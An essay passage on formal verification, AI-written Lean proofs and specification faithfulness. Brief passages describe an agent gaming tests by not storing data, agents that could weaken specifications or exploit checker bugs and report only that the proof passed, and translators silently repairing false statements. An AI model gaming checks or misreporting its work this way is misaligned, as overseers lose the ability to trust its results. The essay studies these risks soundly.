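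In 2025 Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied directly to the 1979 paper. He cited Vladimir Voevodsky, a 2002 Fields medalist whose published work contained an error that went undetected for years. Voevodsky described two such errors in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. One was in a paper written with Mikhail Kapranov. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that their main result could not be true, but could not point to the mistake in their proof. Voevodsky still believed the result until 2013.

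The episode closely resembles the 1979 paper's story of the American and Japanese topologists, except that it took fifteen years to resolve. Voevodsky blamed mathematicians' reliance on reputation. He thought they hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it looks like arguments they know. A proof assistant checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it.

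Paulson also wanted formal proofs to be legible, which is a partial concession to the 1979 paper. The Rocq proof that n + 0 = n, shown earlier, has the line "simpl. rewrite IHn'. reflexivity." These are commands to the proof assistant, and a reader can't tell what each one achieves without running them. A more legible proof would state the intermediate results, in this case that (k + 1) + 0 = (k + 0) + 1 = k + 1. Isabelle has a language for writing proofs in this style. Legibility doesn't make the machine's check more reliable, but it lets people learn from a proof and repair it.

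### What happened when Lean's kernel was wrong

The argument for trusting unread proofs depends on the checker being correct. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with help from AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. The proof was invalid because it exploited a mistake in the kernel.

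Leonardo de Moura describes the repair in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour. The kernel lacked a check on one kind of definition. An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the bug, because another part of Lean catches such definitions before they reach the kernel, so someone had to send the definition to the kernel directly.

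Nanoda did make the check that the kernel had left out, but it had an unrelated mistake. Its developers had fixed that mistake a week before anyone reported the kernel's, and Kumar's file passed only because it was tested with an older version of nanoda. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The case shows how much a second checker helps. Suppose a proof containing an honest mistake has a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of getting past each of two checkers. If the checkers' faults are unrelated, the chance of it getting past both is one in a million. But checkers sometimes share faults. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same mistake as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the design. The one in a million figure also doesn't hold if the author is looking for faults, since someone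 who knows of one in each checker can write a proof that exploits both.

Paulson was unimpressed by independent checkers and did not know of a single case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. His blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 30 July 2026) compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, but that then fails to start. The post recommends an older design, due to Robin Milner, in which the programming language lets only the kernel create theorems. Such a system doesn't need to store proofs, which saves a great deal of memory. Paulson added that Isabelle had also had soundness bugs.

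Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and found several. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. Milner's design stores no proof that an outsider could recheck after someone finds a bug. This matters more when a language model has written the proof.

According to Breitner, people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years, until AI models became good at finding them. Some users also began to worry that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being asked, but still wanted a checker that came with a proof of its own. On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to write one that justified every step in a simpler logic based on set theory. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib,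 but it was too slow to be practical.

Breitner then had Claude write a checker called con-leche and prove the whole program sound. The proof covers both the checker's code and Lean's logic, and it shows that everything con-leche accepts is true when interpreted in set theory. Con-leche therefore can't accept a false statement. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

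A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime system could still make con-leche run incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Two programs built with different compilers would now both have to accept a false proof for it to pass.

Harvey Abramson objected in 1979 that a faulty verifier might approve itself. The proof about con-leche raises a similar concern, because Lean's official kernel checked it. But Lean's kernel rejects nearly all wrong proofs, while Abramson's verifier approved everything. The proof about con-leche could be wrong only if it contained an error that a fault in the kernel happened to let through.

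The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), Marcello Mamino and Lorenzo Bresolin show exactly how much Lean's logic assumes. They prove that Lean's logic can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers if and only if standard set theory can prove it with the added axiom that there are infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size. Someone who accepts this axiom has no reason to doubt a theorem about whole numbers merely because its proof uses Lean's logic.

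### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis based their 1979 argument on how mathematicians work, so mathematics is a fair place to test their view of unread proofs. Pollack's imaginary example became real in September 2026, when Anthropic published a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof, about 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days.

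The company asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at the proof. Buzzard's computer soon ran out of memory. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, Xena, recounts that Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until it could be seen to compile, and that Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof therefore requires access to a large computer, but many more people have that than could referee a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

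The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case for the social process. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The theorem states that each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Asperti and colleagues describe the human proof as the work of about a hundred authors, in some 500 articles totaling more than 10,000 pages. Mathematicians used the theorem for decades, although hardly anyone can have read the whole proof.

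In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version, which AI agents directed by its staff had written in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. This result partly supports both sides. The mathematicians had been right about the theorem, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have expected, but decades of reading and use had left mistakes that machine checking revealed in weeks.

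People still have to read the statement, which is a lot of work for the classification. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group, for instance, the list would probably have been incomplete and the theorem false.

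### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, widely regarded as the most important open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero when s is −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the other points all have real part 1/2.

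Alpöge did not publish an article explaining the proof. The release consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) describes this as probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. One person reading ten seconds a line, forty hours a week, would need about 23 years to finish it.

The statement is much shorter. Mathlib contained it, in two lines of Lean, before the proof existed. In ordinary language, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires it to have one.

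Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask when someone announces that a theorem has been "checked in Lean", especially if AI wrote the proof. He was responding to OpenAI's release in October of 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. People had not yet asked all four questions about many of these. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the day after Alpöge's release and answered the questions one by one.

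| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Yes. It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools matched the theorem to a file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib |
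| Is the proof valid? | Yes. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it |

The question of what the code proves is separate from the question about the statement, because a large body of code can redefine a familiar name. The words "Riemann hypothesis" could appear at the end of 17 million lines of code that had earlier given them a different meaning. Comparing the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib rules this out. The communities also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, which contains only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

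On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded many of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The exported proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche because the released version could not read one type of definition in the proof. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib is identical to the official one. The page gives instructions for repeating the checks, the fastest of which needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

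Claude wrote con-leche and most of the proof, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks. If one model had a systematic flaw, or were trying to deceive people, its work in one place might hide a mistake in another. But the mistake would also have to go undetected by Bailey's nanoda, which does not depend on con-leche, by the official kernel, which is older than any Claude model, and by the dozens of people who compiled the proof for themselves.

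Sutherland told the broadcaster NPR that no one, Sutherland included, understood the proof, but expressed more confidence that it was correct than about "any proof I have ever encountered" (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at "approximately zero" (Hamza Faisal, *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'*, 2026).

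This is hard to reconcile with the 1979 paper's account of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Specialists became extremely confident within a day, before anyone had read the proof. They talked to each other a great deal that day, but about the statement, the checkers and the computers, much as Asperti and colleagues had suggested.

A paper written for people would have taken longer to confirm. Frank Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that another mathematician, after more than a decade of work, released a solution of less than 1,000 pages at about the same time. Readers may learn much more from it than from Alpöge's code, but specialists will have to work through it before anyone can be confident that it is right.

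### Is this an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has checked, but is uneasy about doing so. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman calls believing them "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman doesn't claim to know that OpenAI's results are true, and would have to study them and be personally convinced first.

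Friedman's argument starts from the role of the sceptic in mathematics. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a sceptic, who refuses to believe it until compelled. Mathematicians play both parts. Friedman borrows David Bessis's example that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a line that meets it in three will fail, and the failure convinces them. Lean mechanises the sceptic's part. A person who only reads Lean's result has not tried to refute anything and so has not improved their own intuition.

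Friedman is right that such a person gains no insight. But by this standard mathematicians know very little of what they rely on. Someone who cites the classification of finite simple groups has almost certainly not studied the 10,000 pages of its proof, and trusts about a hundred authors and their referees. Voevodsky's error survived because people trusted a respected author.

Trust in a checker also differs from ordinary trust in an expert, because a doubter can rerun a checker but not a referee's judgement. Rerunning con-leche on the Riemann proof takes a few minutes, and a doubter can also write a new checker and run that. Most people will never do either, so they rely on the word of others. But those others are dozens of people who checked the proof separately and got the same result, and who would have become famous by getting a different one.

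This defence works only if the proof is public. Outsiders have not been able to find the proofs for the 91 open-source libraries, so they cannot rerun them, and Friedman's description fits these libraries exactly. The defence also weakens as proofs grow. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that present methods of independent checking will not scale to developments of that size.

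### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the Riemann proof even though they did not doubt it. Neal McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Alpöge's code is not a proof under this definition. They acknowledge that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

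Part of this dispute is about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede could accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that the checks are an excellent reason to believe it, but still refuse to call the code a proof. Their definition does describe something mathematicians want, though. A good proof often contains a method that works on other problems, and people can reuse a method only if they understand it. Most of the 1979 paper's examples were of this sort. For example, other logicians could not have learned forcing from a bare certificate that Paul Cohen's theorem was true.

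People already understand a little of the Riemann proof. According to Novaknown, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline. The proof takes one enormous quantity, which it never calculates, and bounds it from above and below so that it cancels out. It then relies on a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. With m lifts, the gain grows in proportion to m and the error in proportion to m². When counting primes up to x, the error stays within the permitted limit for up to about √x lifts. The 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis comes from this square root. An outline like this describes the overall argument but doesn't explain why the individual steps work. Alpöge admitted to having "little mastery" of the theory behind the decisive steps.

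Some of the obscurity was avoidable. Alpöge first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and gave this as the reason for not publishing it in English. According to Landymore, he later said that the figure was a joke, and that the proof was really 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary. People can also follow some AI proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker result, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

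Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion". This includes explaining a result, refereeing it, and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". De Millo and colleagues listed most of these activities among the things mathematicians do with a proof, and treated them as the way to find out whether a theorem is true. For the Riemann hypothesis, machines settled whether it was true first, and people are now doing the rest to understand it.

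Someone who uses cJSON wants to know that the parser won't crash and has little need to understand why, so an unread proof can give them most of what they want. A number theorist would get only a small part of what they want from one, but has an easier statement to check. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines, using definitions that many mathematicians have examined, while the theorem about cJSON depends on formal descriptions of a processor and of Linux that far fewer people have read.

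## Who checks that the specification says what was meant?

Most programs have no ready-made statement to prove, as there is for the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody has to write a specification, and a proof checker cannot establish whether it matches what they meant. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis called this a fundamental logical objection to verification, and Maurer, who defended verification, conceded it.

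De Millo and colleagues opened the 1977 version of their paper with a passage in which the logician J. Barkley Rosser asks how anyone could show that a precise definition of logical correctness is the same as a "vague intuitive feeling" for it. Programs raise the same difficulty. To prove that a specification matches what a customer wants, someone would first have to write that down in a formal language, which would only produce another specification to check.

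### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose a shop wants a program that sorts a list of prices. A programmer specifies that no entry in the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof takes one line, because an empty list has no entries.

The programmer notices the problem and adds a requirement that every price in the input appear in the output. This rules out the empty list, but the program may still drop repeated prices. A third version requires each price to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input.

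| Specification | Wrong output it allows for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | an empty list |
| It is in order, and every price in the input appears in it | 1, 3 |
| It is in order, and each price appears as often as in the input | none |

The third version allows only 1, 3, 3. One can prove that it allows exactly one output for every list of numbers, so formal proof can answer some questions about a specification. But it cannot show whether the shop wanted something else. If the shop is sorting orders by price, it may expect orders with the same price to be listed by arrival time. The third version doesn't require this, and the programmer has to ask the shop whether it should.

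AI agents sometimes find gaps like the one in the first version. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed its tests, which evidently did not check whether the data was stored.

Specifying a real component takes more decisions than specifying a sorting program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several threads share. Someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations happen in a single step. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that does formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in stressing how much expertise this takes, but someone does have to make these choices before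 a proof can begin.

### Specifications that are too strong or too weak

People usually find out when a specification demands too much, because they cannot prove that the program meets it. Xena gives a mathematical example, a Lean definition named after Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition, but anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail.

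If a specification demands too little, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. Some of these mistakes come from conventions that a newcomer would not expect. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists several of Lean's. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 and 7 / 2 is 3, and dividing by zero gives 0. Now suppose a bank wants to stop customers from withdrawing more than they have, and a programmer writes the requirement as

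b − w ≥ 0

where b is the balance and w the withdrawal, both natural numbers. Every withdrawal meets this requirement. If a customer with 20 euros takes out 500, Lean calculates 20 − 500 as 0, which is not negative. The programmer should have written w ≤ b.

An impossible assumption has a similar effect. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish and colleagues (2026) tested systems for autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language. They included false statements on purpose, since a faithful translation of a false statement should also be false. One was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A system called Kimina translated the statement but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows from an assumption that is never true, so Lean can prove the translated statement.

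According to Tolmach and Klaus, every specially trained system in the study made silent corrections of this kind, and the systems that were best at translating true statements made the most. This is plausible, since training that rewards a system for producing provable statements would also teach it to repair false ones.

### When one model writes the code, the specification and the proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that a proof has value only if the program and the specification were derived independently of each other. Otherwise, the two might agree because they contain the same mistake.

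Shape of Code's *Formal methods and LLM generated mathematical proofs* describes formal verification as a form of N-version programming, in which engineers write several versions of a program separately and compare their results. On this view, formal verification has two versions, one of which people call the specification, and either may be wrong.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders "over £100". If one person writes the program and another writes the specification, they may disagree about whether an order of exactly £100 qualifies. The proof would then fail at £100, and somebody would have to ask the shop. If one language model writes both, it will probably read the phrase the same way twice, and the proof will succeed even if the shop meant something else. As an invented example, suppose an author misreads a requirement one time in 20. Two independent authors would both misread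 it one time in 400. A single author who uses the same reading in both documents would still be wrong one time in 20, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

However, many bugs are slips rather than misunderstandings. A programmer may know what the program should do and still type the wrong variable name. The same slip is unlikely to appear in the specification, which usually describes the result but not the steps that produce it. The seL4 team wrote both its specification and its code, and still found many such slips through the proof. So De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong to make independence a condition for a proof to have any value.

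A recent case supports the same conclusion. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into formal languages. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Claude worked from the code itself, so its translation was hardly independent of the code. The bugs it found were real, but the exercise did not show that none were left.

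Tolmach and Klaus add a difficulty that the 1979 paper did not consider. A language model often translates a program into another language and then proves something about the translation, which may differ from the program. One research team asked Claude to describe how etcd, a data store that runs on several servers, carries out a protocol called Raft. Claude produced essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. The description was too independent of the program, because Claude had relied on the published paper instead. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

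Gavran (2026) reconsidered the 1979 objections in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* because AI coding had revived interest in verification. According to Aktagon's summary of the post, Gavran thinks the independence argument was weak in 1979 and is weaker now. When the code and the specification conflict, people decide which one to change, and only people can define what "correct" means.

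This is a good answer to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's worry about repeated revision. If a person considers each conflict and asks what the program is for, the revisions bring in new information, and the program and specification that finally agree are better than the first draft of either. In the free delivery example, the failed proof is useful because it makes somebody ask about orders of exactly £100.

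But Gavran's reply assumes that somebody is asked. An agent that has to make a proof succeed can weaken the specification, which may be easier than fixing the bug. Aria and the liblzma project did not let their agents do this, so the reply applies to them, but not to an agent that revises both the code and the specification and reports only that the proof succeeded.

People can also make a decision and fail to carry it through. In *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, Eisele (2026) changed a limit in the design of a shopping-cart program from 30 days to 90. The old tests still passed, and every requirement was still linked to its tests, but the tests did not check the new limit.

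### How often do models get the statement wrong?

The mathematics papers OpenAI released in October reported progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Of the 290 that came with Lean code, about 38, or 13%, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, as Xena reports. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but different result.

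These 38 cases may not be mistranslations. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished. But a reader who sees a paper with accepted Lean code could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result. A reader can avoid this mistake by comparing the main theorem in the Lean file with the one in the paper.

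*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures translation directly, testing models on 227 statements from four university textbooks. The models translate each statement into Lean without proving it, and the benchmark measures whether the translation compiles and whether it means the same as the original. Tolmach and Klaus report that on graduate-level statements, one agent's translations compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. Nearly three in ten of its translations therefore compiled but meant something different from the original.

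Specifications of programs have similar faults. In a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, some left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected correct ones. When other models reviewed the specifications, they missed a quarter of these failures. The CLEVER benchmark also contains faulty reference specifications, so the problem is not limited to quick work by models.

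Meta's experience also suggests that AI reviewers are not enough. In the spring of 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, quote Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book for which Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements, and could not find a translation without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic geometry, the system had succeeded on the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

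Some disagreements about a translation have no right answer. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) therefore tells its judges to separate unfaithful translations from cases they cannot decide because the original wording allows several reasonable readings. "Over £100" might be one of those undecidable cases. A better translator could point out the ambiguity to the shop but would not resolve it.

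### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the difficulty is much deeper than today's error rates suggest. Part of their argument is about proofs. An AI system that has to turn a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may silently replace a bad argument with a good one. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

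The false proof factorised the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the user's argument is still wrong.

They found the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The nearest estimate in the Lean code needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean proof replaces both a bound and the reasoning behind it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they point out that referees still need to check the paper's own argument.

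This matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from the argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system that tries to preserve the argument, so far in Euclidean geometry, by splitting a written proof into segments and translating each one. Preserving the argument matters much less for software. Langley explains in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is right, in theory only the existence of a proof matters. In practice, a proof's structure also affects how easily people can repair it and how much memory is needed to check it.

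The rest of Bastounis and colleagues' argument is a theorem about statements. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients in n and at least nine other variables. For one of these polynomials, the textbook defines N as the smallest n for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and gives the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

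The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. For example, the simpler equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N and r don't exist. Lean still accepts a proof of a careless translation of the remark, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, which makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1.

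Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial in such a list, whether N exists, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem. They can make the question as hard as they like by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition. They conclude informally that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

Like the theorems about enormously long proofs, this theorem is about the worst case. It applies to a system that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none exists. It does not rule out a system that sometimes answers "I don't know", or one that correctly translates every specification a programmer is likely to write. It also gives no reason to prefer human translators, since people have no general method for deciding whether N exists either.

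A translator could also leave the question undecided by writing the condition into the statement, as in "if such an n exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1." This is not quite what the textbook claims, but a reader can see the difference. Programmers do the same when they give a program a precondition. The division program requires y > 0, and its programmer didn't need to know whether anyone would enter a zero.

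Bastounis and colleagues' simplest example is more relevant to software and needs no theorem. Suppose someone asks a system to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and it produces "there are infinitely many prime numbers" instead. Lean will accept a proof of that too. Detecting this mistake doesn't require solving an undecidable problem, and anyone who reads the translated statement can see it.

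### Ways to check a specification

The most direct remedy is to keep the specification short enough for people to read. For *Small undecidable groups and unrecognizable 4-manifolds* (2026), a mathematics paper, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the statements of the three main theorems in fewer than 80 lines of Lean, and the mathematicians checked those lines themselves. That was far less to read than the proof, which Codex also wrote and which has about 28,000 lines.

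Some software has short specifications too. lean-zip's main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, which is easy to understand. But a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it, without saving any space. Short statements can also depend on long definitions. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib.

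Trying a specification on examples catches mistakes that readers overlook. A person chooses some pairs of inputs and outputs, marks each pair as right or wrong, and checks whether the specification accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. For the sorting program, the input "3, 1, 3" with the output "1, 3" would expose the mistake in the second version. The values 0, 0, 0 and 3 expose the mistake in the wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Looking for at least one input that satisfies all the assumptions also helps, and would have exposed the impossible equation 3ˣ = 5.

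This works only for the examples somebody thinks of, and a specification about infinitely many cases may be impossible to run. When the formal object is a model of an existing program, a computer can generate the examples. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, as Anthropic's team did with its Python interpreter. Matching results don't prove that the two are equivalent, and they can't show that the original program did what people wanted.

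Mutation testing, which De Millo and Lipton helped to found, can also help check a specification. In its usual form, a tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing ≤ with <, and reruns the program's tests. If they all still pass, the tests may have missed something. To check a specification, the tool tries to prove that the altered program still meets it. If the proof succeeds, either the change is harmless or the specification leaves something out.

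Suppose the programmer forgot to include r < y in the division program's postcondition and required only x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. The table shows what happens to the original program and three altered ones, with the results for 15 divided by 5.

| Change to the program | q | r | Meets the incomplete specification? | Meets the full specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Loop while y < r instead of y ≤ r | 2 | 5 | yes | no |
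| Remove the loop | 0 | 15 | yes | no |
| Add 2 to q on each pass instead of 1 | 6 | 0 | no | no |

Removing the loop leaves a program that does no division, so a proof that it meets the specification is a clear warning that the specification is missing something. Fonseca and colleagues used a similar change to expose the gap in IronFleet's specification about repeated requests.

This method is more practical when proofs are easy to produce, because every altered program needs a new proof attempt. If the attempt succeeds, the specification allows the change, and a person still has to decide whether that matters. A failed attempt is less informative, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

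Mutation finds requirements that are missing, but not ones that are wrong. Suppose the free delivery program and its specification both include orders of exactly £100, but the shop wanted to exclude them. Changing ≥ to > in the program gives the shop what it wanted, but the proof fails, just as it would if the specification were right and the change had introduced a bug.

Reusing a specification that somebody else wrote for another purpose guards against that kind of shared misunderstanding. Novaknown calls Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis the strongest point of Alpöge's proof, because neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the argument. Anthropic and Theorem got some of the same independence by starting from fuzz tests that programmers had already written. Published standards for cryptography and file formats also help, but whoever translates them into a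 specification can make mistakes, as the wrong constant in libcrux's specification shows.

Reuse also gives more people a reason to read a specification and report its mistakes, which is close to what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted for general components. But reuse can spread mistakes too. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one wrongly translated statement in Mathlib could undermine every result that depends on it.

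A specification for the French railway's payroll would be neither short nor widely reused. The people who wrote it could still run it for past pay periods, compare the results with the old payslips, and investigate every difference. Some differences would probably come from errors in the payslips.

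## Can proofs keep up with programs that change?

Pay rates change, so even a correct payroll program with a correct specification would soon need editing. De Millo and colleagues wrote that the specifications of real systems change daily or even hourly, and that changing a single line might invalidate a proof. Maurer expected that programmers could repair most proofs without much trouble. Neither side had records of anyone trying to repair proofs, but such records now exist.

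### What one changed line does to a proof

The proof for the division program relies on the invariant x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. The table shows whether each part of the proof, considered separately, still holds after each of three small edits.

| Edit | True at the start? | Preserved by each pass? | Gives the postcondition? | Loop stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with q := 1 instead of q := 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
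| Loop while y < r instead of y ≤ r | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Delete r := r − y | yes | no | yes | no |

All three edits introduce bugs, and the failed parts show where the bugs are. The rest of the proof survives.

An edit can also be right and still break the proof. Suppose a website uses the program to find the page on which item x appears, with y items to a page and everything numbered from 0. With five items to a page, item 17 is on page 3, in position 2. The owners then decide to number the pages from 1, so the programmer starts with q := 1. This time the specification has to change too, and the equation in both the invariant and the postcondition becomes

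x = (q − 1)·y + r

At the start, (1 − 1)·y + x = x. After another pass, the right-hand side is q·y + (r − y), which equals (q − 1)·y + r, so it is still x. The programmer can keep the arguments that r never becomes negative, that it ends below y and that the loop stops word for word, because none of them involves q.

### Why callers can ignore the code they call

A proof about a program that calls the division program uses only the division program's contract, meaning its precondition and postcondition. Proofs in Gypsy worked the same way. In Verus, programmers write the precondition after "requires" and the postcondition after "ensures". Jain and colleagues note that a proof in F\* often needs only the postconditions of the functions a program calls.

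If a programmer replaces repeated subtraction with a faster method, the division program needs a new proof, but a hundred programs that call it can keep theirs. Numbering from 1 changes the contract, so somebody has to recheck all hundred proofs. A program that uses q to count full boxes in a warehouse would get one box too many, and its proof would fail.

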